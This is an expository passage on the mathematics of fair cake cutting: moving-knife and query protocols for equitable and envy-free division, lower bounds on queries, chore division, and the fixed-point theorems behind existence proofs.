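Each answer shrinks the difference by at most a factor of 100, so after k queries the difference is still at least 0.01/100^k. An ε-equitable division requires a difference of at most ε, so k must grow at least in proportion to log(1/ε). For an error of one in a million, the minimum is only two queries. The factor of 100 is larger than necessary, because the new gap only has to fit into the half of the old one that the mark leaves free. An adversary could therefore keep almost half the difference each time, which forces at least 14 queries from the same starting numbers.

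The argument depends on there being only one cut. Suppose the densities outside the starting gap are uniform. If player 1 takes [0, 0.4] and also the last 0.004 of the cake, both players get about 0.554, without any query inside the gap. In *A Lower Bound for Equitable Cake Cutting*, Procaccia and Wang (2017) prove a bound of Ω(ln(1/ε)/ln ln(1/ε)) for any number of cuts, which is slightly weaker but also grows without limit as ε shrinks. An exactly equitable division is ε-equitable for every ε, so no protocol with a bounded number of queries can guarantee one, however many pieces the players accept.

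## Envy-free division into single pieces for three players

An equitable division can still leave envy. So can the Dubins–Spanier protocol, because the first player leaves before the others make the second cut. Walter Stromquist removed this cause of envy for three players with a procedure in which everyone can see where both cuts would fall before anyone calls. He published it in *How to Cut a Cake Fairly* (1980), two years after Martin Gardner described the problem in a popular book.

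### A sword and three knives

A referee moves a sword across the cake from left to right. As it moves, each player keeps a knife over the point that they think halves the value of the cake to the right of the sword. If the sword is at x and the middle knife is at y, the pieces are [0,x], [x,y] and [y,1]. A player shouts as soon as they value the left-hand piece as much as the better of the other two. The referee then cuts at the sword and the middle knife.

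The player who shouted takes the left-hand piece. Of the other two, the player whose knife is nearer to the sword takes the middle piece, and the last player takes the right-hand piece. Any rule can break ties.

In the running example, Alice's knife is at (1+x)/2. Carol's knife is always to the left of it and Bob's always to the right, so Alice's knife is the middle one throughout. Carol values the right-hand piece at (1−x)²/4 and the middle piece at three times as much. She shouts when

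1 − (1−x)² = ¾(1−x)²,

which gives (1−x)² = 4/7 and x = 1−√(4/7), or about 0.244. Alice's knife is then at about 0.622, Carol's at 0.465 and Bob's at 0.728. Carol takes the left-hand piece, Alice the middle one and Bob the right-hand one.

| | Carol's piece, [0, 0.244] | Alice's piece, [0.244, 0.622] | Bob's piece, [0.622, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.244 | 0.378 | 0.378 |
| Bob | 0.060 | 0.327 | 0.613 |
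| Carol | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.143 |

Nobody values another piece more than their own. Carol gets exactly 3/7 and is indifferent between her piece and Alice's. Alice is indifferent between her piece and Bob's.

The player who shouts considers the left-hand piece at least as good as either of the others. The silent players consider it no better than the best of the others, or they would have shouted earlier, so they won't envy the shouter if each gets the piece they prefer of the remaining two. A player whose knife is at or to the left of y thinks the middle piece contains at least half of the remainder, and a player whose knife is at or to the right of y thinks the same of the right-hand piece. The owner of the middle knife is therefore happy with either. Whichever player takes the left-hand piece, the other two can each have the piece they prefer.

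The referee cuts at the middle knife so that Alice and Bob don't both want the same piece. If the referee had cut at Carol's knife instead, Alice would have valued the middle and right-hand pieces at 0.221 and 0.535, and Bob would have valued them at 0.157 and 0.783, so both would have wanted the right-hand piece.

The proof that somebody shouts relies on continuity. Each hungry player's knife moves continuously with the sword. A different player's knife can become the middle one only when it meets the previous middle knife, so the cut y never jumps and the values of the three pieces change continuously. The left-hand piece is worth nothing to anyone at the start and is the whole cake at the end. By the intermediate value theorem, each player must at some point consider it exactly as good as the better of the other two.

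A player who follows the rules cannot end up envying anyone, even if the others lie, as long as the others move their knives continuously. If y could jump, a silent player might suddenly prefer the left-hand piece just as someone else shouted for it. As with the Dubins–Spanier knife, honesty is safe, but a player can sometimes get more by lying. Alice would not shout until the sword reached 1/3, and Bob would wait until 0.6. If Carol knew this, she could get almost 5/9 by waiting.

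### Two knives held by one player

In *Cake Division with Minimal Cuts* (2004), Julius Barbanel and Steven Brams reduced the number of moving knives from four to two. Their procedure starts with marks on the cake, and one player then moves both knives while the others watch.

As Brânzei and Nisan describe it, each player marks the point that leaves a third of the cake's value to its right. The player with the rightmost mark becomes player 1 and divides the rest into two pieces of equal value, so player 1 values each of the three pieces at 1/3. The other two players marked further left, so neither values the right-hand piece at more than 1/3 or can strictly prefer it to both of the others. The next step depends on these two players' preferences.

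- If players 2 and 3 can each have a favourite piece, they take these pieces and player 1 takes the last one.
- If both strictly prefer the middle piece, player 1 moves the two knives towards each other, keeping the outer pieces equal by player 1's valuation. The middle piece shrinks to nothing, so at some point player 2 or 3 finds an outer piece just as good and calls "stop". The caller takes that outer piece, the other watcher takes the middle piece, and player 1 takes the remaining one.
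- If both strictly prefer the left-hand piece, player 1 moves the left-hand knife towards 0 and keeps the other knife at the halfway point of everything to its right. The left-hand piece shrinks until one watcher finds another piece just as good. The caller takes that piece, the other watcher takes the left-hand piece, and player 1 takes what remains.

Player 1 always receives one of the two pieces that the knives keep equal. These were worth 1/3 each at the start and have only grown since, while the third piece has shrunk, so player 1 envies nobody.

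For example, suppose Alice shares the cake with Dave and a third player, who both value [1/4, 3/4] uniformly and the rest at zero. Alice's mark at 2/3 is the rightmost, and the other two prefer her middle third, which they value at 2/3. She moves the knives inwards until they reach 5/12 and 7/12. The other two then value every piece at exactly 1/3, and Alice gets an outer piece worth 5/12 to her.

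With Alice, Bob and Carol, Bob makes the rightmost mark, at 0.816, and his other cut is at 0.577. Alice and Carol both prefer the left piece, so Bob moves his left knife towards 0. Alice calls when it reaches 1/√7 (about 0.378) and the other knife is at 0.756. She takes the middle piece, Carol takes the left piece and Bob takes the right piece.

These cuts are the mirror image of those in Stromquist's procedure, so Bob's and Carol's values are swapped. The equitable division from the previous section is also envy-free for these players, so they have at least three different envy-free divisions in the same order.

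| Division | Cuts | Carol's value | Alice's value | Bob's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stromquist | 0.244 and 0.622 | 0.429 | 0.378 | 0.613 |
| Barbanel–Brams | 0.378 and 0.756 | 0.613 | 0.378 | 0.429 |
| Equitable | 0.268 and 0.732 | 0.464 | 0.464 | 0.464 |

A moving-knife procedure stops at one envy-free division without comparing it with the others. In *3 Persons, 2 Cuts*, Brams and Landweber (2018) let the players give their full valuations to a referee, who can then choose an envy-free division that makes the smallest share as large as possible. For Alice, Bob and Carol, that is the equitable division, because no division into single pieces gives all three more than 0.464. This requires far more information from the players than either moving-knife procedure does.

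### Turning knives

Robertson and Webb's rotating-knife procedure needs only one moving knife to divide a flat cake. It begins like the Dubins–Spanier protocol, with each player marking a vertical line that has a third of the value to its left. The player with the leftmost line, Carol in the running example, takes the piece to the left of it. This piece is worth 1/3 to her and at most 1/3 to the others.

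Carol then lays a long knife across the rest and turns it, keeping both sides equal by her measure. As with the long knife on a round cake, Alice must value the sides equally at some angle within half a turn. She calls "stop" at that angle, Bob chooses a side, and Alice takes the other.

Carol values all three pieces at 1/3, so she envies nobody. Alice and Bob each value the remainder at 2/3 or more and receive at least half of it, so neither envies Carol. They don't envy each other either, because Alice values the last two pieces equally and Bob chose first. If the cake is a square whose value varies only from left to right, the knife can stop horizontally, halfway up the cake. Alice then gets 0.408 and Bob 0.483. On the interval [0,1], only one point halves the remainder for Carol, so the knife cannot turn.

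On a round pie, Alice can rotate three knives that run from the centre to the edge, keeping the three sectors equal by her valuation. After a third of a cycle, each sector has moved into the place of the next, so Bob's favourite sector must have changed. When it changes, two sectors tie as his favourite and he calls "stop". The players then choose in the order Carol, Bob, Alice. *Proportional and Envy Free Moving Knife Divisions* lets either Bob or Carol call, and raises the question of why either would, since the other then chooses first. Appointing Bob as the caller in advance avoids this problem, because he needs the tie to be sure of getting a favourite sector.

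### Stromquist's procedure as a moving-knife step

Brânzei and Nisan fit Stromquist's procedure into their definition as a single moving-knife step with four knives and four triggers. The sword is the clock. Each player places their own knife with one Eval query and one Cut query, and the middle position of the three knives gives y. Each player i then has a trigger

h_i = V_i([0,x]) − max(V_i([x,y]), V_i([y,1])),

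which is negative while the player prefers another piece to the left-hand one and reaches zero when the player should shout.

These three triggers are not enough, because the division is guaranteed to be fair only at the first shout, and bisection may find a zero of a trigger that comes later. For example, bisection on Alice's trigger would stop the sword at 1/3. Carol would then value Alice's left-hand piece at 0.556 and each of the other pieces at no more than 0.333.

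A player's trigger can rise above zero and fall below it again, because the sword may cross cake the player hardly values while the middle knife crosses cake the player values highly. A search for a zero of that trigger could then miss the player's first shout, so finding a zero for each player separately and using the earliest one would solve the problem only if every trigger crossed zero once.

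The fourth trigger avoids this by combining the other three. Let u ≥ v ≥ w be the three players' triggers in order of size. The combined trigger is

T = min(u,0) + max(v,0) + max(w,0).

This formula covers the four cases that Brânzei and Nisan list, with one correction. When all three numbers are negative, their text uses the smallest, which would make T jump at the first shout. The correct choice is the largest, which also gives the starting value of −1/2 that they state. The table shows the triggers for the running example.

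| Sword | Carol's trigger | Alice's trigger | Bob's trigger | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.750 | −0.500 | −0.750 | −0.500 |
| 0.2 | −0.120 | −0.200 | −0.600 | −0.120 |
| 0.3 | 0.143 | −0.050 | −0.488 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.370 | 0.100 | −0.350 | 0.100 |
| 0.7 | 0.843 | 0.550 | 0.213 | 0.763 |

T is zero exactly when some player finds the left-hand piece at least as good as the other pieces and the other two players find it no better. Every zero of T, not just the first, therefore gives an envy-free division. In the example, T is zero for every sword position from 0.244 to 0.333. Only Carol wants the left-hand piece in that range, and after 0.333 Alice wants it too.

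If the combined trigger T is only approximately zero, the division is still approximately envy-free. Suppose T is within ε of zero and the player with the largest trigger takes the left-hand piece. If T is negative, this player's trigger is at least −ε, so they envy the others by at most ε. If T is positive, the two remaining players' triggers are at most ε, so neither envies the left-hand piece by more than ε. The positions of the knives still determine which of the two remaining players should take the middle piece.

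A bisection moves the sword to the right when T is negative and to the left when T is positive. If the search halves the interval by Alice's valuation, it first tests 0.5, where T is 0.25, and then 0.25, where T is zero. It stops after two rounds with cuts at 0.25 and 0.625, which give an exactly envy-free division.

The Barbanel–Brams procedure does not need a combined trigger, because a late call does no harm. When player 2 is indifferent between the shrinking piece and the better of the other two, player 3 can choose any piece. If player 3 chooses the shrinking piece, player 2 takes the piece that ties with it. Otherwise player 2 takes the shrinking piece. In both cases player 1 gets one of the two equal pieces. If Alice had stayed silent in the example, Carol would have called when the knives reached 0.268 and 0.732, which is the equitable division. Waiting would have raised the value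 of Alice's piece from 0.378 to 0.464.

### No finite protocol is exact

Exact divisions were quick to find with queries in these examples because the players have many envy-free divisions. At a 2007 seminar, Steven Brams asked whether some finite protocol always finds an envy-free division for three players using two cuts. Stromquist (2008) proved in *Envy-free cake divisions cannot be found by finite protocols* that no finite protocol does so for three or more players who each receive a single piece.

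The theorem applies even to protocols with no fixed limit on the number of queries, as long as they always stop. For example, a protocol could go through all the rational numbers α, ask every player to mark the point where the cake to its left is worth α, and stop once the marks allow an envy-free division. It would always stop if every set of valuations had an envy-free division with rational values. Stromquist constructed valuations for which only one pair of cuts gives an envy-free division, and compared finding those cuts to guessing an arbitrary real number from answers of "too high" and "too low".

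He called these valuations rigid measure systems. In each system, two points x < y divide the cake into three pieces, and two numbers s < 1/3 < t < 1/2 satisfy s + 2t = 1. The players value the pieces as follows.

| | [0, x] | [x, y] | [y, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | t | t | s |
| Player 2 | s | t | t |
| Player 3 | t | s | t |

All densities must also lie strictly between 1/√2 and √2. For example, the players can have x = 1/3, y = 2/3, t = 0.36 and s = 0.28, with uniform density within each third, which gives densities of 1.08 and 0.84.

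Cuts at x and y give envy-free divisions in the orders 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2, because each player then gets a piece worth t. To show that no other cuts work, suppose we move at least one cut.

- If the middle piece only grows, players 1 and 2 both insist on it.
- If the middle piece only shrinks, nobody accepts it.
- If neither cut moves left and at least one moves right, players 1 and 3 prefer the left-hand piece to the right-hand one, so player 2 has to take the right-hand piece. The middle piece gains a sliver at y and loses one at x. Player 2 accepts the right-hand piece only if the sliver at x is worth at least twice as much to player 2 as the sliver at y. Since the highest density is less than twice the lowest, the sliver at x must then be longer. For the same reason, players 1 and 3 value the sliver at x at more than half the sliver at y, which is enough to make both insist on the left-hand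 piece. Nobody takes the middle piece.
- If neither cut moves right and at least one moves left, the mirror-image argument applies.

A protocol must therefore mark both x and y exactly. In the numerical example, it could do this by asking player 1 to mark 0.36 and then 0.72. Stromquist's proof prevents this by changing the valuations whenever an answer would be x or y.

The change is possible because no player's own valuation determines t. Player 1 could also belong to a system with t = 0.361 and s = 0.278, whose cuts are at about 0.3343 and 0.6690. Player 1's valuation stays the same, so the answer to the query is still 1/3, but 1/3 is no longer one of the required cuts. Players 2 and 3 need slightly different densities near the old cuts, but their values at all earlier marks stay the same. If the change in t is small enough, the densities also stay within their limits.

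The protocol may require infinitely many such changes. Stromquist confines them to ever smaller neighbourhoods of the cuts, so the valuations converge to a rigid measure system. For that system, the protocol never marks the required cuts, so it cannot stop with an envy-free division. For more players, the proof uses a larger table in which each player values two neighbouring pieces at t and the others at s. The first and last pieces count as neighbours.

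One pass of the sword is enough to locate the exact cuts. In the numerical example, when the sword reaches 1/3, player 2's knife is the middle one, at 2/3, and players 1 and 3 shout at the same moment. From left to right, the pieces go to players 1, 2 and 3 if player 1 is given the left-hand piece, and to players 3, 1 and 2 if player 3 is given it.

### How many queries an approximate division needs

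O(log(1/ε)) queries are enough to find an ε-envy-free division into single pieces for three players. If the densities have positive upper and lower bounds, this follows from the simulation theorem and Stromquist's procedure. Brânzei and Nisan also simulate the Barbanel–Brams procedure directly, which requires no bounds on the densities.

When players 2 and 3 both want the left-hand piece, the direct search keeps two positions w < z for the left-hand cut. At z both watchers prefer the left-hand piece by more than ε, and at w both prefer some other piece by more than ε. Player 1 marks the point m that halves [w,z] by value, then the point that halves [m,1], and the watchers evaluate the resulting pieces. If both still prefer the left-hand piece, m replaces z, and if both prefer another piece, m replaces w. If only one of them wants the left-hand piece, the search ends, because that watcher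 can take it and the other can take a different favourite.

With Bob as player 1, the search starts with w = 0 and z = 0.577. In the first test, the cuts are at 0.408 and 0.764, and Alice and Carol both prefer the left-hand piece. With cuts at 0.289 and 0.736, Carol still prefers the left-hand piece, but Alice now prefers the middle one, and Bob takes the right-hand one.

Each round takes six queries and halves player 1's value for [w,z], which starts at 1/3. After 19 rounds, that value is below a millionth. If the watchers still agree, player 1 will accept, to within ε, any cuts inside the remaining intervals, as long as player 1 gets one of the two nearly equal pieces. The protocol then fixes one cut and bisects the possible positions of the other cut by player 2's valuation until player 2 is almost indifferent. This last stage also takes O(log(1/ε)) queries.

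Brânzei and Nisan prove a matching lower bound of Ω(log(1/ε)) with the adversary method that they also use for equitable division. Stromquist only had to keep each mark away from two points. For an approximate division, the adversary has to keep marks out of an interval around each point, since a mark close to the point would be good enough. The adversary starts with the following values.

| | Left-hand part | First gap, from 0.34 to 0.35 | Middle part | Second gap, from 0.67 to 0.68 | Right-hand part |
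|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| Player 2 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Player 3 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.35 |

If the protocol cuts at 0.34 and 0.67, for instance, every player values the left-hand piece at least 0.01 less than some other piece, so whoever receives it envies somebody by at least 0.01. More generally, if each gap is worth k to everyone, any division with both cuts outside the gaps leaves some player envying another by at least k/100.

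Suppose the protocol asks player 1 to mark the point where the cake to its left is worth 0.355. The adversary answers 0.345 and places a new gap, one hundredth as long, to the right of this mark, at about 0.3467. It must also shrink the other gap, to a new one at about 0.6734, so that player 1 still values the left-hand and middle parts equally. It then adjusts the values of players 2 and 3 around the new gaps to restore the pattern in the table. Brânzei and Nisan check that the adversary can always do this, whichever player is queried, while keeping all densities between 1/√2 and √2.

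After q queries, each gap is worth at least 0.01/100^q to every player, so the envy is at least 0.0001/100^q. Reducing the error to 10⁻¹² therefore takes at least four queries, and each further query can add at most two decimal places of accuracy. The upper and lower bounds agree up to a constant factor, and the lower bound holds even if the protocol may evaluate and cut at any point.

Brânzei and Nisan extend the lower bound to any larger number of players, but rigid measure systems cannot yield a stronger bound. These systems depend on a single unknown number, because player 1's valuation determines all the cuts once player 1's value of t is known. Player 1 can therefore slide one knife from the point where the cake to its left is worth 1/n toward the point where that cake is worth 1/2, adjusting the other knives to match, until the division is envy-free. For any fixed number of players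 with such valuations, bisection simulates this movement with O(log(1/ε)) queries.

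## Envy-free division when players may receive several pieces

Stromquist's impossibility theorem and the lower bound of Ω(log(1/ε)) queries both assume that each player receives a single interval. If players accept several intervals, two of them can use Austin's procedure to make pieces that both consider exactly equal. They can then let everyone else choose first, because they don't mind which pieces are left.

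### Three players

William Webb's procedure starts like the rotating-knife procedure, so in the running example Carol's mark at 0.184 again fixes the first piece. Carol and Alice then halve the rest with Austin's two knives, because Carol cannot halve part of an interval by turning a knife. They agree on [0.388, 0.796] as one half, and the remaining stretches on either side form the other. Bob chooses one of the three pieces, then Alice does, and Carol takes the last.

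The division is envy-free for the same reasons as with the rotating knife, and Bob, Alice and Carol again get 0.483, 0.408 and 0.333. The procedure uses a few queries and one moving-knife step, and it makes three cuts according to *Proportional and Envy Free Moving Knife Divisions*.

Saul Levmore and Elizabeth Early Cook published a procedure in 1981 that does not use Austin's. Alice cuts the cake into thirds X, Y and Z. If Bob and Carol prefer different pieces, they take them. If both prefer X, a referee slides a knife across X, and Alice keeps a second knife at the point that halves the part already passed. One half goes with Y and the other with Z. Eventually Bob or Carol finds one of these combined pieces as good as what remains of X and calls "stop". The caller takes that combined piece, the other watcher takes the rest of X, and Alice takes the other combined piece. Alice values the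 combined pieces equally, and each contains a whole third. When both prefer X, the procedure uses one moving-knife step and four cuts. Levmore and Cook also proposed a version for four players, but it fails in some cases.

### Four players

In 1997 Brams, Taylor and Zwicker published a four-player procedure that uses Austin's procedure up to six times. Suppose Alice and Bob share the cake with Erin, whose density is 3(1−x)², and Frank, whose density is the mirror image, 3x². The players first divide most of the cake.

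1. Alice and Bob use Austin's procedure three times to make four pieces that both value at 1/4.
2. Erin trims her favourite piece until it ties with her second favourite, and sets the trimming aside. If two pieces already tie as her favourites, she trims nothing.
3. The players choose in the order Frank, Erin, Bob, Alice. If Frank leaves the trimmed piece, Erin must take it.

Alice and Bob make the pieces in the table, which also gives everyone's values before the trimming.

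| | [0, 1/8] and [7/8, 1] | [1/8, 1/4] and [3/4, 7/8] | [1/4, 3/8] and [5/8, 3/4] | [3/8, 5/8] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Erin | 0.332 | 0.262 | 0.215 | 0.191 |
| Frank | 0.332 | 0.262 | 0.215 | 0.191 |

Erin and Frank both want the piece made of the two ends. Erin trims off [0, 0.024], which is worth 0.070 to her and almost nothing to Frank. Frank takes the trimmed piece, Erin takes the piece she now values equally, and Bob and Alice take the remaining two pieces.

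Nobody envies anyone at this stage. Frank has no envy because he chose first, and Erin has none because she had two tied favourites and Frank could take only one. Either Frank or Erin always takes the trimmed piece, so Alice and Bob each get an untrimmed one.

The players still have to divide the trimming. Alice cannot envy Frank however much of it he gets, because even the whole trimming would only restore his piece to its original value of 1/4. Brams and Taylor call this an irrevocable advantage of Alice over Frank, and the remaining steps depend on it.

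4. Erin and Bob use Austin's procedure three more times to divide the trimming into four parts that both value equally.
5. The players choose in the order Frank, Alice, Erin, Bob.

Frank chooses first again. Alice chooses before Erin and Bob, and she does not envy Frank because of her irrevocable advantage. Erin and Bob consider all four parts equal. In the example, Erin ends up with 0.279. If Erin had taken the trimmed piece in step 3, she and Frank would swap roles in the last two steps.

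As described, the procedure takes up to 13 cuts, six for each of the two divisions into four parts and one for the trimming. Brams and colleagues give a maximum of 11. Peterson and Su (2002), in *Four-Person Envy-Free Chore Division*, mention that the procedure's inventors reduced the cuts for making four equal pieces from six to five. If both divisions use five cuts, the maximum falls to 11. On an interval, however, some pairs of valuations need all six cuts.

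### Five players

Brams, Taylor and Zwicker (1995), in *Old and new moving-knife schemes*, asked whether any moving-knife procedure gives an envy-free division for five or more players. With five players, two who agree on all the parts can still choose last, but the other three have to choose before them. If those three are P, Q and R, choosing in that order, Q needs an irrevocable advantage over P, and R needs one over both P and Q. Trimming gives advantages only to the two players who made the equal pieces, and only over players who hold trimmed pieces, so at least one of the required advantages is missing whichever three players choose first.

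Amin Saberi and Ying Wang published a five-player procedure in 2009. They represented the irrevocable advantages as arrows between players and found a new way to add arrows within a bounded number of steps. Brânzei and Nisan's simulation theorem covers this procedure, Webb's procedure and the four-player one, so bisection can approximate all three.

### Dividing chores

A chore is something that everyone wants less of, such as a lawn to mow. Each player now rates how burdensome every piece is, and envies anyone whose share seems less burdensome than their own. For two players, cut-and-choose still works, with the chooser taking the less burdensome piece. *N-Person Envy-Free Chore Division* (2009) credits Oskui with the first exact solutions for three players, one with moving knives and one without.

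Peterson and Su's procedure for three players first treats the chores as a cake and uses an envy-free cake procedure, such as Stromquist's, to assign each player the portion they consider largest. Each player then gives that portion to the other two. For Carol's portion, Carol and Alice use Austin's procedure to agree on two halves. Bob takes the one he considers smaller, and Alice takes the other. The players divide Alice's and Bob's portions in the same way.

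Carol does not envy Alice because she considers her own part of Bob's portion no larger than Alice's part of it. Carol also has at most half of Alice's portion, while Alice has exactly half of Carol's portion, which Carol considers the largest. The same argument works for every pair of players. If the running example's densities represent costs, the procedure gives Alice at most 0.311 of the total cost, Bob at most 0.193 and Carol at most 0.286.

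For four players, Peterson and Su adapt the trimming method. Alice and Bob again make four equal pieces with three calls to Austin's procedure. If Erin and Frank consider different pieces the smallest, everyone can immediately take a piece they consider smallest. Otherwise they agree on which piece is smallest, and the procedure continues as follows.

- On each of the other three pieces, Erin and Frank mark how much they would have to remove to make it as small as the smallest one. The players remove the smaller of the two amounts. Erin and Frank therefore still consider the untrimmed piece at least tied for smallest. Suppose that Frank's marks determined at least two of the three trimmings.
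- Bob returns some trimming to the piece he considers smallest, so that it ties with his second smallest.
- The players choose in the order Alice, Bob, Erin, Frank. Bob must take the piece he enlarged if Alice leaves it, and Erin must take a piece trimmed at her own mark if one remains. These rules leave Frank one of his smallest pieces.

Only Erin or Frank can end up with the untrimmed piece. Bob has an advantage over that player, because he valued all four pieces equally before the trimming and his own has since become smaller. The tie he created ensures that his piece lost at least a third of the total trimmings by his measure, so he can take on another third without envying that player.

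Alice and whichever of Erin and Frank does not hold the untrimmed piece now divide the combined trimmings into four equal parts. The holder of the untrimmed piece chooses first, then Bob. Three parts are left when Bob chooses, so the smallest is, by his measure, at most a third of the trimmings.

The table compares the procedures, all of which have a constant bound on the number of steps. The step counts include only moving-knife steps, not the accompanying queries.

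| Procedure | Players | Maximum moving-knife steps | Maximum cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Levmore–Cook | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Brams–Taylor–Zwicker | 4 | 6 | 11 |
| Saberi–Wang | 5 | constant | constant |
| Peterson–Su, chores | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Peterson–Su, chores | 4 | 6 | 16, or 15 with a modification |

### Exact protocols without knives

In the 1960s, John Selfridge and John Conway independently found a three-player protocol that needs no moving knives. It resembles the four-player procedure but has one cutter instead of two. According to Harvey Mudd College's *Envy-free Cake Division*, the protocol opens with one player cutting the cake into thirds and another trimming a piece to create a tie for largest. The third player then chooses a piece, followed by the trimmer and then the cutter. The trimmer must take the trimmed piece if it is still there.

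One of the two non-cutters now has the trimmed piece, and the other divides the trimming into three equal parts. The holder of the trimmed piece chooses a part first, and the original cutter chooses second. The whole protocol takes at most five cuts and, according to *An Improved Envy-Free Cake Cutting Protocol for Four Agents* (2018), fewer than 15 queries.

This method does not extend directly to four players. One player can make equal pieces with Cut queries, but the four-player method needs pieces that two players consider exactly equal, and no finite protocol can guarantee those. In 1995, Brams and Taylor found a different method that works for any number of players and always stops, but the number of queries depends on the valuations and has no fixed bound. For the next two decades, four players could divide a cake in a bounded number of steps only by using moving knives. Saberi and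 Wang found a simple query protocol that gave each of four players at least a quarter of the whole cake without envy, but it left some cake undivided.

Leftover cake is the main difficulty. In later protocols, one player is said to dominate another when the first would not envy the second even if the second received all the remaining cake. Once everyone outside some group dominates everyone inside it, the outsiders can leave with their pieces, and the group can divide the rest.

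The players can create domination by allocating parts of the remainder without envy until someone values what is left less than their advantage over another player. *Cutting Down the Tower* (Ye and Bai, 2026) describes a subroutine that reduces one player's value for the remainder to at most (n−2)/n of what it was. With four players, each call at least halves that value. An advantage worth a millionth of the remainder may therefore take 20 calls, and one worth a billionth may take 30. Since advantages can be arbitrarily small, this method alone does not bound the number of calls.

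Haris Aziz and Simon Mackenzie solved this problem in 2016, first for four players and then for any number. Their general bound is a tower of six n's, n^n^n^n^n^n. For n = 3, a tower of only three n's is about 7.6 trillion. Sokolov reduced the bound to about n^(8n²) in 2023, and several researchers reduced it much further within three months in 2026.

| Protocol | Type | Queries for n players |
|---|---|---|
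| Aziz and Mackenzie, 2016 | deterministic | a tower of six n's |
| Sokolov, 2023 | deterministic | n^(8n²(1+o(1))) |
| Ye and Bai, September 2026 | deterministic | n^O(1)·2ⁿ |
| Mackenzie and Suzuki, October 2026 | randomized | n³⁰ on average, up to logarithmic factors |
| Farhadi and Hajiaghayi, November 2026 | randomized | O(n¹² log n) on average |
| Aziz, November 2026 | deterministic | O(n⁷ log n), or O(n⁶ log n) in a variant |

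Ye and Bai treat small advantages differently from large ones. If Alice only slightly prefers her own piece to another, they add a little cake to the other piece so that she will accept it instead. The players can then exchange pieces to create larger advantages elsewhere. If her advantage is large, a limited number of further divisions shrinks the remainder enough for her to dominate the other player.

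*Exact Envy-Free Cake Cutting with Polynomial Expected Queries* (Mackenzie and Suzuki, 2026) gives a randomized protocol that also compensates players with small amounts of cake and uses random points to decide where to cut them. The protocol checks every result before accepting it, so its running time depends on chance but every division it returns is exactly envy-free. *The Query Complexity of Envy-Free Division* (Farhadi and Hajiaghayi, 2026) reduces the average number of queries and obtains the same bound for chores. Mackenzie and Suzuki have since announced an average of about n⁵ queries for cake.

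Aziz's deterministic protocol achieves a polynomial bound by using another kind of halving search to find a suitable trimming. At first, any of the n! matchings of players to pieces could be right. The protocol keeps an estimate of what each player would receive under each matching, and tests the median estimates. Either the test finds the correct trimming, or it identifies a player whose median estimate is too low and rules out at least half the remaining matchings. For ten players, about 22 halvings are enough for all 3,628,800 matchings. The search ends with an exact answer because the list of matchings is finite, whereas bisecting an interval may never reach the exact point.

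Each test takes O(n⁴) queries, and a trimming needs O(n log n) tests. The protocol repeats the trimming at most about n² times, because each repetition creates a new pair in which one player dominates another. The total is therefore O(n⁷ log n) queries. The variant calls the trimming routine only O(n) times, which saves a factor of n. Aziz also obtains O(n⁷ log n) for chores.

Ariel Procaccia proved in 2009 that deterministic protocols need at least on the order of n² queries for n players. Farhadi and Hajiaghayi extend this lower bound to randomized protocols and to chores. They also show that if a resource has both desirable and undesirable parts and there are three or more players, no upper bound on the average number of queries holds for all valuations, even if the protocol may leave some envy and sometimes fail.

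### What the knives still offer

Players who accept several pieces can divide a cake alone, or chores alone, exactly and without envy, using no moving knife and a constant number of steps for any fixed number of players. Moving knives can still reduce the number of cuts. Webb's procedure takes three cuts, whereas the Selfridge–Conway protocol may take five. For three-player chores, Peterson and Su's procedure takes eight, whereas Oskui's discrete protocol may take nine. For four players, *Cake Division with Minimal Cuts* gives an envy-free procedure with at most five parallel cuts, although it describes the procedure as complex. Brânzei and Nisan point out that Aziz and Mackenzie's general protocol, by contrast, produces highly fragmented pieces.

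The procedure with up to 11 cuts has simpler rules than the discrete four-player protocols. Aziz and Mackenzie's original four-player protocol takes close to 600 queries. *An Improved Envy-Free Cake Cutting Protocol for Four Agents* describes that protocol as quite complicated and presents a version that is easier to follow and takes fewer than 180 queries.

But a moving knife requires the players to judge infinitely many positions, as Plus Magazine observes. If bisection replaces the knives, the six calls to Austin's procedure can take more than 300 queries in total to reduce the error to about a millionth. The improved discrete protocol for four players removes envy completely with fewer queries.

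## Why solutions guaranteed by fixed-point theorems are harder to find

A moving-knife protocol produces an exactly envy-free division for three players in which each player gets a single piece. Stromquist and Woodall proved in 1980 that such a division exists for any number of players, but their general proofs don't use moving knives. Hollender and Rubinstein note that these proofs and a later one by Francis Su rely on tools such as Brouwer's fixed-point theorem and Sperner's lemma, which don't provide an efficient way to find the cuts.

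### Brouwer's theorem on a line and in a square

Brouwer's theorem states that every continuous function F from the d-dimensional cube [0,1]^d to itself has a fixed point, a point x with F(x) = x. For d = 1, this follows from the intermediate value theorem. Let f(x) = F(x) − x. Since F(0) ≥ 0 and F(1) ≤ 1, we have f(0) ≥ 0 and f(1) ≤ 0, so f is zero somewhere in [0,1]. For example, if F(x) = 1 − x², then f falls from 1 to −1, and bisection finds the fixed point x ≈ 0.618, which is also the equitable cut between Alice and Bob.

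In a square, F(x) − x is an arrow with a horizontal and a vertical component, and both must be zero at the same point. Nesting two bisections may not find such a point. For each height y, the inner search finds a point where the horizontal component is zero, and the outer search uses the sign of the vertical component there to choose the next y. But the inner solution may jump as y changes, as in the earlier example s³ − s = t, and the vertical component can then change sign without being zero at any point the inner search finds.

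### Sperner's lemma

Sperner's lemma, from 1928, is a discrete counterpart of Brouwer's theorem. In one dimension, it concerns a row of points, each labelled 1 or 2. If the first point is labelled 1 and the last is labelled 2, the label changes an odd number of times along the row, and therefore at least once.

In two dimensions, Sperner's lemma concerns a large triangle divided into small ones, with every vertex labelled 1, 2 or 3. The three corners of the large triangle have different labels. A vertex on one of its sides has the label of one of that side's two ends, and vertices inside can have any of the three labels. Under these conditions, an odd number of the small triangles have all three labels.

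Su proves this in *Rental Harmony* (1999) by treating the large triangle as a house and the small triangles as rooms. An edge with labels 1 and 2 is a door. A room with all three labels has exactly one door, and every other room has two or none. The outer doors all lie on the side between corners 1 and 2, and the one-dimensional lemma shows that their number is odd.

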